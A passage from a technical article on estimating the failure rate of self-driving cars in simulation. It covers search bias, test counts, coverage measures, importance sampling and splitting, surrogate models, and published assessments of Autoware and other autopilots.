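In random testing, each run is drawn independently from the scenario distribution, so every *qᵢ* equals the failure probability *p* and the product is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the 3/*n* rule. In an adaptive search, *qᵢ* depends on which scenarios the program tries, and it can be zero in every run even if *p* is large.

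Suppose the braking car has a second fault. It never brakes for anyone who steps out between 48 and 49 m ahead, because a lamp post hides them. About one step-out in 35 happens there. A tester searches distances from 15 to 60 m with a program that starts at 40 m and moves the pedestrian closer as long as the score falls. The program soon reaches 15 m, where the car stops with 1.7 m to spare, and spends the rest of its 3,000 runs nearby without finding a failure. In 3,000 random step-outs, the car would have hit about 85 people because of the lamp post.

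Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, reported that practitioners were asking how much assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it finds no bugs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and alter them further, so their chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who trusts them may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer than they indicate. Their own estimators correct for the bias, but they measure the chance that the fuzzer's next input will reveal a bug. The equivalent for a car is the chance that the next scenario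 in the search fails, which is not the failure rate on the street.

### Three thousand tests or 1.8 million

For random tests, the number needed follows directly from the limit. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios, the assessor needs

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

tests without a failure. Corso and colleagues give a different formula for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With *p*₀ for the limit, it requires

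$$2e^{-2Np_0^2} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.84 \text{ million}$$

Both answers are valid, but the second requires about 600 times as many tests as necessary. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any quantities between 0 and 1, so it doesn't use the fact that pass-or-fail results vary very little when failures are rare. The gap widens as the limit gets stricter. For a limit of one in a million, the exact calculation gives about 3 million tests and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.8 trillion. An assessor who has found no failures has no reason to use the looser formula. The Bayesian approach that Corso and colleagues also describe agrees with the exact calculation. If every failure probability is equally plausible at the start, it requires 2,994 tests for the original limit.

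### What coverage justifies

Since a search gives no failure rate, testers often stop when they have covered enough of the scenario space. How much they have covered depends on how coverage is measured.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the scenario space that contains no test. When distance is the only parameter, fifteen tests spaced every 5 m from 0 to 70 m have a dispersion of 2.5 m. If a car passed them all, any stretch of distances where it fails could be no longer than 5 m. But 23% of step-outs fall between 40 and 45 m, and the stretch behind the lamp post fits between two tests. Keeping the same spacing for ten parameters would take 15¹⁰ tests, or about 577 billion. Corso and colleagues describe an easier version, which averages the distance to the nearest test over a grid. Its value depends on the grid, so eight tests placed 10 m apart score 100% on a 10 m grid but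 11% on a 1 m grid.

Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. With tests at 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, the stretch from 20 to 50 m contains every test but only 43% of the range, so the discrepancy is 57%. A low value shows that the tester neglected no large part of the range. When tests are evenly spread, the share that fail also estimates how much of the range is dangerous. For the original braking car, the dangerous part is 13.3 m out of 70, or 19%, although only 0.043% of step-outs end in a collision.

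Combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations of parameter values that appear in at least one test. If weather, light and street width have three values each, three tests can include every value, nine can include every pair, and all 27 triples need 27 tests. The nine tests have a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that appears only in rain, at dusk, on a narrow street. De Gelder and colleagues describe one measure that treats each parameter separately, so it would not show that this combination was untested. Even when the tests include all 27 triples, each test uses only one of the infinitely many distances at which a pedestrian could step out.

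Coverage measures based on scenario types depend on how finely the types are defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) notes that a database easily reaches full coverage if its only categories are driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, and leaves suitable target values to future work. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) states that when software groups scenarios by their features, coverage is only as good as the list of features. If lamp posts are not on the list, coverage figures will not show that the tests left them out.

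Some testers instead stop when new types of scenario no longer turn up. But as de Gelder and colleagues explain, nobody knows the total at which the count will level off. *STADS* (2018) uses a method from ecology to address this, treating kinds of program behaviour as species and estimating the chance that the next test reveals a new one. The Good-Turing estimator, explained in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, estimates this chance by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 10 types of scenario appear only once among 5,000 random recordings, the next recording has about a 0.2% chance of showing a new type.

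For software, this figure is also an upper limit on the risk. According to *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026), the chance that the next input reveals a bug is no higher than the chance that it reaches new code. This reasoning doesn't hold for urban driving, because a car can fail in a type of scenario that it has already passed. For example, it could pass a step-out at 40 m and fail one at 12 m, though both are the same type. The count can also level off because the search is stuck, as when the program in the lamp-post example settles near 15 m and finds nothing new.

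### Guarantees attached to a search

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester may conclude when the search uses up its budget without finding a failure. Its algorithm divides the space of inputs into boxes. As in Bayesian optimisation, it runs some simulations in each box and fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to predict a range for the robustness of untried inputs. It labels a box safe if the predicted ranges throughout the box lie above zero, and failing if they all lie below zero. It splits undecided boxes and tests again until every box is labelled or has reached a minimum size, or the budget runs out. It then estimates the share of the input space that fails, with a probabilistic bound on how much of the space it has mislabelled.

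Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter whose software pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. At each starting height, they ran the algorithm 50 times, using up to 5,000 simulations per run.

| Starting height (ft) | Attempts that found a crash | Estimated failing share | Upper confidence limit |
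|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 | – |

Random sampling found no crash in 250,000 simulations at 2,338.4 feet, so Part-X's four successes are impressive. At 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found no crash either, but it could not rule out a small region of test conditions in which the aircraft would crash. In the closest run, the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch. Pedrielli and colleagues leave the assessor to decide whether to accept such a result or continue testing.

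The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The system must behave the same way whenever the inputs are the same. Its robustness must be bounded, and smooth within each of several regions, though it may jump between them. The settings of the statistical model must be known, and the model must fit the first runs in each box. A narrow fault threatens this last assumption, because if the first runs all miss the stretch behind the lamp post, a model that does not account for the fault will fit them very well.

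Part-X also measures a share of the input space, which is not how often failures occur in use. The lamp-post stretch is 1.4% of the 70 m range but contains 2.8% of step-outs. An assessor who knows the scenario distribution can convert one into the other with

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le k\,V$$

where *V* is the failing share and *k* is the distribution's highest density divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the same range. For the bell curve of distances, *k* is about 3.5, which is tolerable. For ten independent parameters with the same shape, it is 3.5¹⁰, or more than 250,000, and a failing share of one in a million would then be compatible with a failure in every fourth scenario.

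*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys a method that needs no model of how robustness varies. Among 1,000 random runs, each is equally likely to be the worst. After 999 runs, the chance that the next one will score worse than all of them is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This takes a third of the 2,995 tests calculated above, but the guarantee is weaker because it is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the assessor might have drawn, and a lucky set can make the system look safer than it is. The method also requires all 1,000 runs to come from the same distribution, so runs chosen by a search do not qualify.

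Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that three common falsification toolboxes, S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI, do not give a failure probability. Their own method does, but the tester must know the distribution of the disturbances, and that distribution must not depend on the state of the system.

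For a limit as loose as 1 in 1,000, it is simpler to run 2,995 random tests in addition to the search. These would take about 19 hours on one computer at 22.5 seconds each, the average in the Foresee study of city driving.

### Does passing a hard scenario mean passing easier ones?

Testers who concentrate on hard scenarios often assume that a system that passes them will also pass easier ones. This is true of the original braking car, since a car that can stop within 14 m can stop within 40 m. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested the assumption on eight openly available autopilots. Four consist of separate modules (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), and four are end-to-end AI systems (InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive).

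In every scenario, the tested car has to cross or join the path of a vehicle that has priority and is approaching at the speed limit. Another vehicle stands still beyond the point where the paths meet. Moving either vehicle further away makes the scenario easier, because any safe way of driving in the harder version remains safe. Li and colleagues varied both distances and sorted the failures into these categories:

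- **Transition failure:** the car misjudges the point at which it can go instead of waiting, and sets off into too small a gap.
- **Irrational safety failure:** the car passes one case and then fails an easier one.
- **Irrational overcaution:** the car waits although it could safely go.
- **Overall failure:** from a given starting position and speed, the car fails at every combination of distances, by making no progress or by driving unsafely.

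In the table, percentages are the share of test cases with a transition failure, and fractions are the share of starting states with an overall failure.

| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lane | Crossing with yield signs | Crossing with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | No progress, 4/4 | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; no progress, 2/4 | 47.5% | No progress, 2/4 |
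| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe, 4/4 |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | No progress, 2/2 | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| TransFuser | 6.8% | No progress, 2/2 | 71.5% | No progress, 2/2 |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | No progress, 2/2 | Unsafe, 2/2 | Unsafe, 2/2 |

According to the text of the study, only one of the two starting states for LMDrive at yield signs was unsafe, and LMDrive sometimes took the wrong route.

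Five of the eight autopilots failed cases that were easier than ones they had passed. Apollo did so in 3.9% of lane changes, InterFuser in 1.7% of merges and 3.8% of lane changes, MILE in 7.3% of crossings with traffic lights, TransFuser in 4.2% of merges, and LMDrive in 4.9% of merges. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of merges.

The researchers chose the distances, so these percentages are not failure rates in traffic. The results also don't show that the other three autopilots are consistent. LGSVL, for example, failed every case at traffic lights, so there were no passes there to compare. But a single exception refutes the assumption for a given autopilot, so an assessor cannot take it for granted.

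A related assumption is that a car which completes a manoeuvre safely would also do so if the test began partway through. Seven of the eight autopilots braked differently when the test began partway through, and all eight accelerated differently. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed through that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 m more. The Carla autopilot crossed an intersection safely when it started at 5.0 m/s, but collided when the test began 2.7 m further on, at the speed it had reached there the first time. This is a problem for any search that saves time by testing only a few seconds of a longer drive, as Foresee does, because the car may pass the short version and fail the full one.

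### Testing the search

An assessor can measure what a search misses by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many go undetected. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends this for fuzzing and calls it the best estimate of the defects remaining in a program. It also describes this count as an ordinal measure, which can rank two searches but cannot give the number of real defects left.

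For a car, the planted faults might include a slower reaction, a missed sensor reading and a blind stretch like the one behind the lamp post. Some should be narrow and lie where the score gives no warning, and the people running the search should not know where they are. If the search finds all of 20 planted faults, the assessor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that kind, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This figure may not apply to a neural network's real faults, because the evidence that planted faults resemble real ones comes from ordinary programs, and a neural network's mistakes may be different.

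A second search helps if it works differently from the first. Two programs that minimise distance would both end up near 15 m, whereas one that looks for scenarios unlike any tried before might reach the lamp post. Checking with Part-X takes less computation, because it can take the tests from another tool and show which boxes they leave undecided without running new simulations.

When two searches do find failures, their overlap can be used to estimate how many remain. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the searches have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is probably too low, because failures that are hard for one search to find tend to be hard for the other.

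The assessor also needs a record of the search methods, the score, the range of every parameter, the number of runs and the stopping rule. The record should state how many runs required the car to react. In an example from Li and colleagues, two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed and could collide within 5 m of the merge point. If the vehicles' distances from that point differ by more than 10 m, a car that ignores the other vehicle still passes the test.

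Random tests also need a record of every attempt, because reporting only a clean batch can make a car look safer than the full results would. A car that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 scenarios has a 5% chance of passing all the tests in a random batch of 2,995. If its developer keeps running new batches until one is clean, the chance of succeeding within 14 attempts is better than even.

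## Estimating the failure probability in simulation

Random tests that produce no failures give only an upper limit on the failure probability. Estimating the probability itself requires runs that fail, and a good system seldom fails. Several methods therefore make failures common in the simulation and then correct the estimate to account for this.

### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest estimate is the share of random runs that fail. For *n* scenarios drawn from the scenario distribution, it is

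$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_i) \notin \psi\}$$

A second batch of runs would give a slightly different answer. The typical error, as a fraction of the true probability *P*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

For the braking car, *P* is 0.00043, and reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 233,000 runs, of which about 100 end in a collision. When failures are rare, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures.

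At 22.5 seconds per run, the average in the Foresee study, 233,000 runs would take one computer two months. For a system that fails once in a billion runs, the same precision would require 100 billion runs, which would take about 70,000 years.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the assessor draws scenarios from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure then receives a weight that undoes the exaggeration. Multiplying and dividing by *q* shows why this works:

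$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\, p(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\, \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\, q(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}$$

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, so the assessor can estimate it with

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_i) \notin \psi\}, \qquad w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}$$

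If the proposal makes a scenario 100 times as likely as it is in real use, a failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure.

For the braking car, take a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 8 m but move its centre from 40 m to 13.3 m, the edge of the failure region. Half of all runs then end in a collision. Dividing one curve by the other gives the weight of a step-out at distance *d*:

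$$w(d) = e^{(d - 26.67)/2.4}$$

Here are six distances spread roughly as the new curve would spread them:

| Step-out | Outcome | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Collision | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 8 m | Collision | 0.00042 | 0.00042 |
| 12 m | Collision | 0.00222 | 0.00222 |
| 15 m | Safe stop | 0.0077 | 0 |
| 19 m | Safe stop | 0.041 | 0 |
| 25 m | Safe stop | 0.50 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.00267, and dividing by six gives 4.5 in 10,000, close to the true 4.3. The even spacing helped, since six random draws would typically be off by about 80%. For a relative error of 10%, the assessor needs about 380 runs instead of 233,000, which cuts the time from two months to less than two and a half hours.

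In theory, an even better proposal would generate only failures, each as likely relative to the others as in real use. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one run would give the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, so in practice the assessor can only approximate this proposal.

### Moving towards the failures in steps

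Choosing 13.3 m relied on knowing where the car fails. When the system is a black box, a program has to find a good proposal itself. Corso and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which starts with a proposal close to the scenario distribution and keeps the most dangerous runs, usually between 1% and 20% of them. It then fits a new proposal to those runs, using their weights, and repeats until enough runs fail. If the program keeps the nearest tenth of the step-outs, the centre of the curve moves from 40 m to about 26 m in the first round.

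The method needs a family of distributions to choose from, such as bell curves, and the failures may not fit any member of the family. Multilevel splitting avoids this by dividing one rare event into several less rare ones. In the example, each stage keeps the nearest tenth of the remaining step-outs:

$$P(d<13.3) = \underbrace{P(d<29.7)}_{0.1} \times \underbrace{P(d<21.4 \mid d<29.7)}_{0.1} \times \underbrace{P(d<15.3 \mid d<21.4)}_{0.1} \times \underbrace{P(d<13.3 \mid d<15.3)}_{0.43}$$

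The product is 0.00043. The program starts with, say, 1,000 random step-outs and keeps the nearest 100. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, then moves each copy at random, consistent with the scenario distribution, so that the copies spread out over distances below 29.7 m. It repeats these steps until it reaches the failures.

With 1,000 runs at each of the four levels, the relative error would be about 17% if the runs were independent. The real error is larger because copies of the same run are not fully independent. Splitting therefore takes more runs here than the well-placed bell curve, but far fewer than random sampling. The tester also does not have to guess the shape of the failure region. According to Corso and colleagues, splitting works better with large numbers of disturbances than the cross-entropy method does.

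### A stand-in for the system

When each simulation is slow, an assessor can use a few hundred runs to train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts whether the system will fail. The assessor then estimates the failure probability on the surrogate, where extra runs take almost no time. For the braking car, repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 70 m locates the edge of the failure region to within a centimetre in 13 runs. The bell curve then gives the failure probability without more simulation, provided the region has only one edge.

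Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied a surrogate to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator produced the images. The team varied the angle of the approach, usually near 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

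In each round, the program chose three new images for different reasons. The first came from a region where the surrogate was uncertain, the second from the predicted edge of a failure region, and the third from inside a predicted failure region. In the first two cases, the program initially favoured conditions that are common in real approaches. After 333 rounds, the team estimated the failure probability by adding up the surrogate's predictions over a grid of 250,000 points, each weighted by its probability in use:

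$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\hat{g}(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

Here *ĝ* is 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images, but the estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000. Random sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs, too few for a precise estimate.

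Nobody knows the true failure probability of the runway detector, so the method was tested on three invented problems with known answers, where its errors were below 1%. A further test, with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, shows why the program needs all three kinds of image. The error was 3.6% with all three, but 94% when the program only refined the edges of failure regions, because it could focus on one region and miss the other.

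The detector had only two inputs, and a fine grid quickly becomes impractical with more. Moss and colleagues also stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches. They were using the method to supplement the usual DO-178 procedures for FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

Corso and colleagues describe another way to train a surrogate, which is to use earlier versions of the same system. A half-trained driving program crashes often, so the surrogate can learn from many examples which situations are dangerous. This works if the finished program fails in related ways, but it does not help with faults that the final round of training introduced.

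### Choosing each disturbance according to the situation

A bell curve over a single distance is easy to move. In a longer scenario, the tester chooses disturbances at every step, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

Small mismatches at each step can multiply into a very large weight. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the final weight is nearly 14,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

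State-dependent sampling addresses this by letting the proposal depend on the current situation. Let *v*(*s*) be the probability that a run now in situation *s* will end in failure, and *s*′ the situation that disturbance *x* leads to. The ideal proposal is

$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps forward with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits. The probability of a collision is 0.2 if the pedestrian steps forward and 0.001 if not. The overall probability of a collision is then 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.003. The ideal proposal makes the pedestrian step forward in 0.002/0.003, or about two thirds, of the runs.

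In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) prove that this rule produces failures in the same proportions as real use would. Multiplying the step probabilities cancels every *v* except the first and the last. The last is 1 because the run ends in failure, so every run has the weight *v*(*s*₀), the failure probability from the starting situation.

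*v* is hard to compute. Dynamic programming computes it by working backwards from the failures, but this requires a table of every possible situation. In a simulated left turn, each vehicle had 900 possible states, so five vehicles had about 590 trillion combinations. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer instead solved the problem separately for the tested car paired with each other vehicle, then trained a neural network to combine the solutions. Their approach found more failures than random sampling or the cross-entropy method, with both two and five vehicles.

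*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) replaces the table with neural networks that choose the proposal at each step. The paper tests this method, called SPAIS, on four simulated systems, repeating each estimate ten times with 50,000 runs. The results table shows the average error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

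| System | True failure probability | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" values are estimates from 10 million random runs. For the pendulum, those runs would have contained about 200 failures, which gives the estimate an uncertainty of about 7%. The comparison therefore cannot reliably show an error smaller than the 6% found for SPAIS.

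### When a precise estimate is far too low

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction, and its estimates averaged 54% below the true value. They also varied little, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over the ten repetitions, so an assessor who repeated the estimate to check it would have become more confident in the wrong figure.

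The braking car can produce a much larger error. Suppose it also has the fault behind the lamp post and never brakes for anyone who steps out between 48 and 49 m ahead. An assessor who does not know this makes 380 runs with the curve centred on 13.3 m. The chance that any of them lands in that stretch is about 1 in 800. If none does, the estimate is about 4.3 in 10,000, with an apparent error of about 10%. The car actually fails in 2.9% of step-outs, which is 67 times the estimate.

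The formula is still unbiased, so its average over very many repetitions would be correct, but that doesn't help an assessor who makes the estimate once. In the one case in 800 where a run hits the stretch, that collision has a weight of nearly 9,000 and the estimated probability is about 23, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

A simple protection is to draw half the runs from the original scenario distribution and half from the moved curve, so that no weight can exceed 2. For the car without the lamp-post fault, reducing the error to 10% would then take about 850 runs instead of 380. If the car has the fault, about 12 of those runs will reveal it.

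This protects only against faults that are fairly common in use. Suppose instead that only one step-out in 2,000 happens in the place hidden by the lamp post. Multilevel splitting also begins with ordinary random runs, and with 1,000 runs at the first level it would miss this place about 60% of the time. The final estimate would then be less than half the true failure probability, because each later level samples step-outs closer to the car and further from the lamp post.

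*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the cross-entropy method and splitting can both underestimate the failure probability without any warning sign. It proposes estimating an upper bound instead of relying on a single figure. The method first trains a neural network to separate safe scenarios from failures. It then finds the most likely points of the predicted failure region, called dominating points, and builds a proposal distribution around all of them, so that the sampling does not concentrate on a single kind of failure.

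The guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that making a failing scenario more extreme cannot make it safe. Under this assumption, if the braking car stops for a pedestrian at 15 m, it will stop for anyone further away. All its failures must then occur below 15 m, so the failure probability is at most 8.9 in 10,000. A safe stop at 13.5 m would lower the bound to 4.6 in 10,000. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) develops such bounds further and applies them to driving algorithms.

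A bound is more useful than a point estimate that may be far too low. However, the lamp-post fault violates the bound's assumption, since the car stops at 15 m and fails at 48 m. Li and colleagues tested eight autopilots, and five failed cases easier than ones they had passed. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the assumption holds for the system under test before using the bound. The search for dominating points also assumes that the disturbances follow bell curves.

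### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The same sampling idea can be applied to whole streets. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues tested a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles that had learned to make dangerous manoeuvres. They trained these vehicles with dense reinforcement learning, which removes uneventful stretches from the training data and keeps the moments that could lead to a crash, such as another driver running a red light.

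Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method reduced the number of test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, and reduced time and cost by a factor of 1,000. Either figure is plausible if the tested car's failures resemble those the virtual drivers learned to provoke.

The traffic's manoeuvres must be chosen to endanger the tested car before much of its driving has been observed, so they are chosen using a surrogate for the car. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), who include Feng, warn that the estimated crash rate may be too low if the tested car is unsafe in situations that the surrogate handles safely, because the traffic will rarely create those situations. They combine several surrogates and adjust the weight of each as results come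 in. In simulated overtaking, this needed fewer tests than the earlier method. Several surrogates cover more kinds of failure than one, but they can still all miss the same kind.

### The two-part assessment of October 2026

In October 2026, Liu's group published a procedure that an independent assessor could apply without access to a car's software. It consists of a test of set scenarios and a simulation of whole drives. The results for Autoware.Universe are in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

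The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test, and a 2025 version of the study called it the Driver Licensing Test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For that skill, the team calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each case and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They then chose cases of low, medium and high risk, with more from the high-risk range, and ran each three times. The car failed the skill if it collided in any run.

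Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 71% of runs where an oncoming vehicle entered its lane and in 56% of runs where another vehicle turned left across its path. It was often overcautious in the skills it passed.

The method in Part I of the study converts passes in every test case into a confidence level, which is not a failure rate. It assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and it skips cases that require little or no reaction. For cut-ins, it sets the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Like orthogonal monotonicity, these assumptions need testing for each car.

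The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a car's crash rate by having it drive laps of a simulated Mcity, the university's test site in Ann Arbor, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Other simulated drivers sometimes make mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle. The team adjusted how often these drivers make each kind of mistake until the simulated crashes resembled those in police statistics. Simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data.

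To make crashes more frequent, the program looks for the vehicle most likely to endanger the tested car. It scores each manoeuvre by

$$\text{criticality} = P(\text{manoeuvre}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{manoeuvre})$$

Suppose a driver brakes hard with probability 1 in 10,000 and changes lane with probability 1 in 100. Hard braking would cause a crash one time in ten, and a lane change one time in 10,000. Multiplying the two probabilities for each manoeuvre gives hard braking ten times the criticality, so the program chooses it far more often, and the importance weight later corrects for this. The chance of a crash comes from a model of human driving, so the concern that Yang and colleagues raised applies here too.

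After about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. At one roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around an entering vehicle. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. At a junction, the car stopped for a vehicle that faced a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

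These discoveries are valuable, but Autoware's crash rate was easy to measure. It crashed about once every 330 miles, so ordinary random simulation would produce 100 crashes in roughly 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, 100 crashes would take 33 million miles. Accelerated testing is most needed for such a car, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there. The result therefore does not show how accurate the method would be for a car that is nearly ready for release.

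The estimate also leaves out perception errors, an important source of failures. The team gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of having it find them with its own sensors. If the car tended to overlook pedestrians in camera images, this test would not detect it.

### Combining scenarios into one risk

An assessor who tests scenario types separately can combine the results with the sum that Op den Camp and de Gelder propose. With *λᵢ* for the exposure of type *i* in encounters per hour, *Pᵢ* for the probability of a collision in an encounter, and *Sᵢ* for the average number of deaths per collision, the total risk is

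$$R = \sum_i \lambda_i\, P_i\, S_i$$

The table puts the braking car's step-outs, at one per 100 hours and with 2% of collisions fatal, next to two invented hazards.

| Scenario type | Encounters per hour | Collision probability | Deaths per collision | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.01 | 4.3 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Another driver runs a red light | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
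| Another vehicle cuts in | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.005 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | | 11.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Cut-ins have by far the smallest collision probability and would need the most simulation for a precise estimate. But even if their true risk were twice as high as estimated, the total risk would rise by only about 5%. Once a rough estimate has shown that step-outs contribute most of the total risk, the assessor should spend most of the effort on them.

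The sum is correct only if no collision belongs to two types. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving and wet brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 6. It then needs 17.5 m to stop and hits 24.6 pedestrians in 10,000 step-outs. The correct combined figure is

$$0.9 \times 4.3 + 0.1 \times 24.6 = 6.3 \text{ in } 10{,}000$$

If an assessor lists "step-outs" at 4.3 in 10,000 and then adds "step-outs in rain", the total rises to 6.8 in 10,000. This counts the step-outs in rain twice, because the first figure already covers all driving time, wet or dry. Ciuffo and colleagues' warning about adding up residual risks applies to such lists. The assessor can avoid the double counting by splitting each type into cases that cannot overlap, such as step-outs in dry and wet conditions.

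Simulating whole drives, as in the Driving Intelligence Test, avoids the problem because each crash is counted only once. It also includes risks that a car creates for itself, such as by lingering in another driver's blind spot. However, the assessor needs a believable model of all the traffic, and may find it harder to tell which hazard an error in that model affects. A manufacturer can use both approaches and investigate any large difference between their totals.

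Severity needs a separate estimate. The Michigan team sorts crashes into four classes by the difference in speed at impact, from under 5 mph to over 15 mph. Converting those classes into expected deaths requires injury data, which differ between pedestrians and vehicle occupants.

### Can the simulator be believed?

All these estimates describe a simulated car. If the simulator gives the braking car a reaction time of 0.4 s instead of its real 0.5 s, the stopping distance falls to 12.3 m and the failure probability to 2.7 in 10,000. That is 37% too low, and more runs would not correct it. An assessor who has reduced the sampling error to 10% should therefore usually improve the simulator next.

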